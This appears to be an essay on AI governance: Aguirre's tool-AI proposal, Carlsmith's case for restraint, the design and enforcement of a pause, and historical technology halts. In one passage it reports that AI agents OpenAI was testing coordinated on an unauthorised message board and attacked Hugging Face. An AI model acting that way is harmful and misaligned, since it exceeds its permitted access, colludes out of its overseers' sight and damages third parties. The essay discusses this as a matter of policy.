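Knowing whether AI-discovered drugs pass trials more often than others would be more informative. If they passed the second phase 60% of the time, about 12 in every hundred would get through overall. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, looks for early clues in a few closely watched candidates, but so few drugs can't establish a success rate.

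There is better evidence that AI can help find disease. MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, tested an AI system that only reads mammograms. Screening with its support found 29% more breast cancers than standard screening and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer women will die, but it is much closer to a benefit for patients than a protein in a test tube is.

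### A proposal to stop short of superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that humanity can get "(almost) everything" it wants from AI without superintelligence. He thinks the most acute danger comes from combining autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (doing many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them very well).

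An AI system is easier to control if it lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous without being especially intelligent. A highly intelligent system can answer questions on any subject and leave every action to people. Aguirre calls such systems tool AI, and he wants developers to build many of them.

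He would hold companies strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, so that a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A regulator would also license systems in tiers, with the strictest requirements for the most capable.

He would back these rules with two hard limits on computation. No more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations could go into producing an AI system's output, including its training, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. As of March 2025, no trained system had reached the first limit.

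A fixed limit on computation becomes looser as methods improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of AI in general, a developer in December 2026 could do about five times as much within the limit as in March 2025. After five years, the developer could do nearly a hundred times as much. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and Aguirre accepts that computation might eventually stop being a useful measure.

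Even a narrow system can be dangerous. One that is expert in virology and only answers questions could help someone make a plague, so Aguirre would regulate it more strictly.

### Defensive technology

The Foresight Institute has published two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers that describe such a world in more detail. In one, developers improve controllable tools and leave AI agents with little independence. In the other, which is about "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), people speed up technologies that protect them and avoid putting any single organisation in charge. For example, a neighbourhood might have a small electricity grid that earns money in normal times and can disconnect and keep running when the national grid fails.

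This matters because one of the main arguments for superintelligence is that it would protect people from other disasters. If better vaccines and sturdier power supplies could do part of that job, it would make sense to wait longer. Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Under the timing rule for background risk, cutting the background risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year would lengthen the best wait from about 30 years to 37.

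The details of the d/acc scenario are open to dispute. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's announcement says that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of electricity, and that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient. The scenario also includes the possibility that rich communities could afford good backup systems while poor ones remained vulnerable. And a sturdier grid would do little to protect people from a virus, so someone assessing d/acc should ask which disasters each technology would prevent.

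### Do the best results need general systems?

General models did the nine-loop calculation and much of the best recent work in mathematics, so narrow tools probably can't do everything. If they could, people could have the benefits of AI at a much lower risk.

They are also catching up in biology. On MotifBench, a computer test of protein design, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the required standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI has released, did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. RFdiffusion may still be ahead in the laboratory, where its developers originally reported a success rate of 19%, compared with OpenAI's 11%, but this comparison is rough because the two teams ran different experiments.

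Narrow tools have also had great successes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. Aguirre notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models for coding, analysis and writing alongside specialised models for predictions in their own field. Science would probably suffer if researchers had to give up either kind.

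Aguirre can accept all this, because he would allow tool AI to be general and highly capable as long as people decide what to do with its answers. The results in mathematics weaken his position only if the systems needed a dangerous amount of independence to produce them.

Many scientists already use AI roughly as he recommends. When developing a research question, the academics studied by Liao and colleagues usually supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or assess it. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz instead let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. It found connections between his calculations and ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were correct but of little interest until specialists steered the work towards questions they cared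 about.

That is encouraging for tool AI, but it describes models that still benefit from human guidance. As models improve, supervision may slow them down more than it helps. A mathematician can let a model work alone for a week and then check the proof, but a biologist who lets one run a laboratory for a week may find it harder to learn what the model did.

Researchers could test how much autonomy matters by giving the same model the same problems twice, once with freedom to act and once with a person approving each important step. If the supervised version solved nearly as many, science would lose little under Aguirre's proposal. It would also help to know how much computation went into the best results so far. Companies often keep these figures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the systems responsible would fit within his limits.

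Forecasts of what people would lose by stopping have a poor record. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb as saying that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. That may still be true, but if developers had stopped there, they might have missed the Millennium Prize result without anyone knowing.

### Would limited systems stay limited?

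A programmer can turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having another program carry out each answer. Aguirre admits in a footnote that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others. He suggests training systems to be bad at long-term planning or to avoid questions about what to do.

Competition makes the problem worse. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose rivals make faster and better decisions with AI. The executive keeps getting good advice, understands less and less of it, and ends up just clicking "yes, go ahead". Aguirre means this as a warning about more powerful systems, but a company using tool AI would face the same temptation to remove the approval step.

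Demand for AI that acts for itself is already strong. Among the quantitative social scientists that Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. In the trial, 31% of those given free access later paid for it, although the group hadn't produced more papers.

Aguirre mainly replies that liability would change the incentives. Suppose that removing human approval would earn a company an extra $1 billion a year, with a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $300 billion. If the company had to pay for the disaster, its expected cost would be $3 billion a year, so it should keep human approval. But a company worth $50 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected cost would be only $500 million a year, and it would still expect to profit from taking the risk.

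He would therefore make executives personally liable, in some cases under criminal law, and let judges halt dangerous work. This should help with disasters that courts would survive. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so for the worst cases his plan depends on licences and computation limits that governments are able to enforce.

The best evidence would come from industries where human approval slows work down. If companies and armies keep a person in charge even when this makes them slower than their rivals, limited systems may stay limited. If the person ends up only clicking to approve, as in Aguirre's story, a rule requiring human approval will offer little protection.

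### Does ending ageing need superintelligence?

Aguirre concedes that without superintelligence it will take longer to achieve immortality and cure all diseases, and calls this "a real cost". How much longer depends on whether researchers mainly lack ideas or experiments.

Suppose stopping ageing with tool AI would take 40 years, with 20 years of thinking and 20 years of experiments that have to be done one after another. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to 20 years. If it also needed only half as many experiments, it would take 10 years. Someone aged 70 might live long enough to see ageing stopped on one of these timelines but not on another.

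The testing bottleneck is therefore some reason to favor tool AI, because a superintelligence would also have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. Finding out directly whether a drug makes people live longer takes decades. But a sufficiently capable system might learn much more from each experiment, build faster laboratories, or find a reliable early sign that a treatment works. Nobody knows how much it could speed up testing, and its success is an assumption in the models that put a value on longer lives.

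Researchers can track whether better AI reduces the number of experiments needed for each success. At OpenAI's success rate, a laboratory has to test about nine new protein designs to find one that works. If later models cut this to two, and their drugs also passed clinical trials more often, systems short of superintelligence might provide most of the benefits. If success rates stopped improving even as the models got better, researchers would have to work out whether the obstacle was a lack of intelligence or something that intelligence can't fix.

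Benefits that nobody has thought of can't be measured in this way. Aguirre answers that people can develop more powerful systems later, once they know how to make them safe, and that nearly everyone would still get to enjoy the results. Most of the experts whom the Foresight Institute interviewed for its tool AI scenario also preferred that future, at least for the near term. They were not a representative sample, and Aguirre was one of them. One commenter was surprised by their preference, because only one of 39 people who answered his own survey on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents, though he noted that his question implied a permanent ban. One of the project's organisers replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim stage and might have reacted very differently to the idea of a permanent one.

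## Would restraint work, and could it be undone?

A plan to use tool AI for now and build more powerful systems later needs restrictions that last for some years and are then lifted. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the basic case for such restrictions. Making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers who don't have enough could lose control of what they build. Carlsmith complains that some opponents of restraint admit this could happen and, in effect, plan to die if it does. He works at Anthropic but says he speaks only for himself.

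An ideal pause would bind every developer, start and stop at the right moments, and have no side effects beyond the delay. Carlsmith thinks a wise civilisation would accept such a pause for at least a few years. He estimates that waiting is worthwhile if each year cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts background existential risk or individual deaths. He expects a pause to meet that threshold easily for years, though perhaps not for decades. Most of his essay is about the side effects of real pauses.

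### What forms could restraint take?

A company can restrain itself. If it is six months ahead of its rivals, it can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race.

A government can restrain every company in its territory, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than about international action. A company would submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system is safe, and would have to wait for a neutral body to approve it. The regulator wouldn't need to build any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them.

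A milder rule would slow developers rather than stop them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that waiting periods of this length would delay automation only slightly.

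| Form of restraint | What it could buy | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One company burns its lead | Months at most | Rivals may be too close behind |
| One company drops out | Staff and money for safety research | The other companies carry on |
| Waiting periods | Weeks or months | Too short to matter much |
| National regulation | Longer, within one country | Foreign developers carry on |
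| International limits on computing power | A few years, perhaps more | Secret projects, or members leave |
| One bloc forces the rest to stop | Possibly decades | War, or permanent rule by that bloc |

### Would less careful developers get ahead?

Carlsmith thinks AI development may be less hopeless than the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly, so your country is safer going slowly if its rival does too.

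Suppose you value a future led by your country at 100, one led by the rival at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.5 if you win a race, 0.4 if the rival wins, and 0.9 if both hold back. If the rival is sure to race, winning is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and losing is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, so you should race. If the rival holds back, racing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63. Each country should therefore hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the other to wander off. A government that announces that its rival is bound to race may therefore help cause the race.

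This works only if both sides believe in the danger. A leader who puts the risk of extinction at 1% in every case values racing at 99 and holding back at about 69, and will race whatever the rival does.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, hopes for a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, starting at the last possible moment, when very advanced AIs can help with research. He therefore opposes asking those companies to stop now even if others don't, because they would lose the lead they might need later.

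Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop training new models, move its staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. He admits that this would be hard, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone. But a company with a six-month lead could wait two months to see whether others will join and still be four months ahead.

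The same disagreement arises between countries. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

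Which of them is right depends largely on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. If it takes six months and the American lead is nine months, the United States can do the work without an agreement. If it takes five years, as Lifland's phrase "many years" suggests, no lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China could provide the time. Carlsmith adds that advocates of restraint are often too reluctant to admit that restraint could help an authoritarian government gain permanent dominance.

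### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold and let companies keep selling their existing models. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

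How much surveillance a pause needs depends on what it restricts. Computing power is fairly easy to monitor, and inspectors could count chips without reading people's private messages. A handful of companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

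Research into better methods is much harder to monitor because it needs far less equipment. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, and a halving time between 5 and 14 months would mean the project with a tenth of the computing power needs between 17 months and nearly four years. A pause would probably slow this research by leaving it with fewer people and less computing power for experiments, but AI that helps with research could speed it up.

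Stopping the research itself would mean monitoring scientists around the world, which Carlsmith finds very frightening. Even then, a government might cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no effective means of verification, and ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years afterwards.

Hodak's objection is therefore strong against a ban lasting decades but fairly weak against a pause of a few years on the largest training runs. Hendrycks's pause is indefinite, so it could start as a short pause and become a decades-long ban. Every few years, regulators would have to lower the limit on the size of training runs and inspect many more buildings. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He also mentions that countries might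 deliberately build their data centres where others could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

### Pause to do what?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 of them had found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that he quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents. Patel answered by asking, "Pause to do what?" and said that a pause now would make an AI takeover more likely.

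Patel would support a pause at a later stage, to make sure the AIs about to automate AI research are well monitored, well aligned and able to align their successors. Amodei once had a similar doubt about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

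The best length for a pause depends on its purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the technique, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. Copying human brains into computers might produce faster researchers, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. He would rather have AIs do most of the alignment research, which could take much less time.

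The purpose of a pause also determines what it must allow. AIs can't do alignment research if the rules forbid running advanced models, and researchers can't study a new generation of models if nobody may train one. A total ban is simpler to enforce, but it stops some of the work that would make lifting the ban safe.

Patel's advice to wait assumes that governments will still be able to restrain AI development later. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how they could lose that ability. If training a dangerous system becomes cheap enough for thousands of organisations, for example, inspecting a few data centres will no longer work. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise wants governments to act before another warning shot.

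An early pause might also make the public less willing to accept a later one. Most people accepted the first Covid lockdowns, but later ones became unpopular. A commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* thinks this comparison is misleading, because a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people's daily lives. That is plausible if existing systems keep running, but less so if the pause causes a stock-market crash.

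### Would progress jump when a pause ends?

Patel also warns that chips would continue to accumulate during a pause. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year and the amount needed for a given result halves every eight months. After three years, developers would have 8 times the computing power and could do about 23 times as much with each unit. Lifting all restrictions at once would then allow a jump in capacity of about 180-fold. Without the pause, developers would have made the same gain in smaller steps over the three years, with chances to notice trouble along the way.

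Regulators could avoid the jump by raising the limit gradually. If they let the most capable system grow fourfold every six months, the backlog would take nearly two years to use up, and they could stop if a new system behaved badly. Carlsmith prefers an arrangement like this to a single pause after which the race resumes. He would keep restrictions in force at every stage and let developers move to the next stage when they meet its safety standard.

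Governments could also limit the number of chips. This would reduce the backlog, but it would make AI more expensive for hospitals and schools too. Hendrycks's plan would do little to reduce the backlog, because companies that still sell their existing models have a reason to keep buying chips.

### Would a pause ever end?

Even people who take the risk seriously often worry that a pause could become permanent. The pause campaigner Holly Elmore writes in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that several people have told her they fear "AGI will never get built" if a pause succeeds. Bostrom also worries that governments might keep extending a moratorium they introduced as brief. He prefers a brief pause with a specific purpose, shortly before full deployment.

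This matters because waiting has option value only if people can still deploy the system afterwards. In the earlier example, deploying at once was worth 40, and waiting to learn whether the system was safe was worth 90 before subtracting the losses from delay. If a permanent pause is worth nothing, waiting is still better unless the pause has more than a 56% chance of becoming permanent. With the imperfect test, which made waiting worth 62, the limit is about 35%. At Irving's 50% risk, deploying at once is worth less than nothing, so even a permanent pause would be better.

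A long pause is also easier to undo than extinction. If people in 2040 fail to restart AI development, people in 2060 can try again. Grace compares critics who worry that a pause would be permanent to someone on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She suspects that her opponents trust the present generation much more than later ones to make good choices.

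Grace's argument assumes that people who want to restart will be able to. wolajacy doubts this, arguing that AI progress depends only on steadily improving chips and on investment that grows because investors expect it to keep growing. In wolajacy's view, a pause would frighten investors and end that growth, much as the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, frightened the markets. AI progress would then depend on better chips alone.

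But better chips alone would eventually make frontier training affordable again. Suppose a frontier training run costs $10 billion when a pause begins, and the cost of computing halves every two years. After 20 years the same run would cost about $10 million, which a university could afford, so nobody would need to revive the investment boom. It would take longer if chips improved more slowly, as they might if AI companies stopped paying for them. A pause like the one Hendrycks proposes would also do less financial damage than a total halt, because companies would still earn money from their existing models. So wolajacy's argument makes a long delay plausible, but not a permanent one.

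Political obstacles may be harder to overcome. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the possible jump when it ends, and the more nervous governments may be about ending it. An international body would also need a way to approve new systems. Carlsmith points out that a company can show a national regulator its secrets and be reasonably confident that they will stay secret, but the United States could hardly show a safety case to inspectors who might work for China. A hidden Chinese project could use any secret method that leaked. Rivals might therefore find it easier to agree to a pause than to agree on how to end it.

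The parties to a pause could write the restart into the agreement. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates like those Forethought recommends for new institutions, which would also make it harder for the enforcers to entrench themselves. But an expiry date could end a pause before researchers have learned anything. Carlsmith also warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or near-unanimous agreement among experts, because people could then go on waiting after delay had become more dangerous than deployment.

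Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doesn't expect humanity to have that option, because enforcement will be too imperfect. This makes it hard to combine the two most popular objections to a pause, which are that less careful developers would carry on and that the pause would last forever. A pause could last forever only if somebody stopped all of those developers. A critic can still fear both outcomes by giving each some probability, or by expecting democracies to stop permanently while other countries don't.

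A pause is most likely to become permanent if it is very strongly enforced. A world authority that could detect every secret project might also be able to suppress anyone who campaigned to lift the ban. Grace's confidence that later generations can change course applies much better to a treaty between several independent countries.

### What happened to other technologies?

Matuschak's *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an earlier essay by Grace, which lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety's sake, including nuclear energy, medical research and genetics. The list shows that restraint is possible even when it could cost money. Some of these cases also show that a halt can last a long time.

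| Technology | What stopped | How it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists suspended some experiments in 1974 | They agreed on safety rules in 1975 and went back to work |
| Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them | The US government paused funding in 2014 | It resumed funding in 2017, with a review of each project |
| Psychedelic drugs as medicine | Most research on people stopped after a strict US drug law of 1970 | Researchers slowly took it up again from the 1990s |
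| New American nuclear reactors | Regulators approved no construction from 1978 to 2012 | Two reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 |
| Japanese nuclear reactors | Operators shut them all down after the Fukushima accident of 2011 | They had restarted 14 of 54 by the end of 2024 |
| Cloning people | Many countries banned it | It hasn't |

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is the most encouraging case. In a 1974 letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to suspend experiments that might create dangerous microbes, and called for an international meeting to decide what to do next. At that meeting, at Asilomar in California in 1975, the participants matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment and recommended that most of the work continue. American officials relaxed their rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and patients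 were using insulin from engineered bacteria by the early 1980s.

This pause ended quickly, in part because its organisers wanted to do the experiments themselves and had planned the meeting that would end it. The equipment was also cheap, so nobody had to persuade investors to come back. Scientists could test a weakened microbe in a sealed laboratory, but nobody yet knows how to contain a superintelligence.

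The history of American nuclear power supports wolajacy's worry. The federal government never banned new reactors, but orders collapsed in the 1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made things worse. When a consortium finally built two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, it had few experienced suppliers or workers. The reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

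Restarting AI development would be expensive too, but engineers would still have the old models, programs and papers, and the models could help. Electricity companies could burn gas instead of building nuclear reactors, but if AI has no good substitute, people will want it back more urgently. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* predicts that AI will eventually drive most economic growth, and compares pausing it now to pausing electricity in 1880. If so, a long pause would be very costly, but a permanent one would be less likely, since few countries would give up most of their growth forever.

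Few people want to clone themselves, so the absence of human clones is weak evidence about whether people would give up something they badly wanted. The reactors and the psychedelic drugs are better evidence, and both came back after about a generation. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future can accept a gap that long, but someone who cares about people alive today may not. At the present rate, about 2.1 billion people would die during a halt as long as the one in American reactor approvals.

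### Where do governments and campaigns stand?

Governments have so far agreed on principles but have not agreed to stop anything. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) responded to a week of speeches at the United Nations that September. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

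The following week, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms this way: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

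On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The companies' position has moved. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democracies coordinate the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably, but objects that Amodei shouldn't be the one to set the pace, since he leads the company that is winning the race. Some employees sound more worried than their employers. In Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic is happy to have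 signed a letter in favour of pacing, but is gloomier than its tone suggests. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction, or worse, at about 40%.

These proposals differ in what would satisfy them.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
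| Aguirre | Developing and releasing AI without a licence | A company's guarantee that the system is safe and controllable |
| Amodei | The pace of development | Risk assessments, outside tests and waiting periods |
| Sanders | Advanced AI for now, superintelligence permanently | For superintelligence, nothing |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Human control, independent checks and beneficial use |

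Most of these conditions require evidence of safety or control, and none requires agreement on a desirable future first. The 2025 statement's condition of public support comes closest, because voters could withhold support until they liked the future being proposed. Britain's mention of beneficial use could also start a discussion about what AI is for, but countries can agree that curing malaria is beneficial without agreeing on anything more ambitious.

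Aguirre makes the strictest demand that a company could in principle meet. He wants the guarantee before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. If regulators took "guarantee" literally, nobody could give one, and the licence would work like Sanders's ban. If they accepted a good safety case, the licence would be closer to what Carlsmith recommends.

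Some campaigners doubt there is time for any of this. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence by about early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and thinks avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He therefore recommends pressuring AI companies and California's government. He would turn to Congress and the Trump administration if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.
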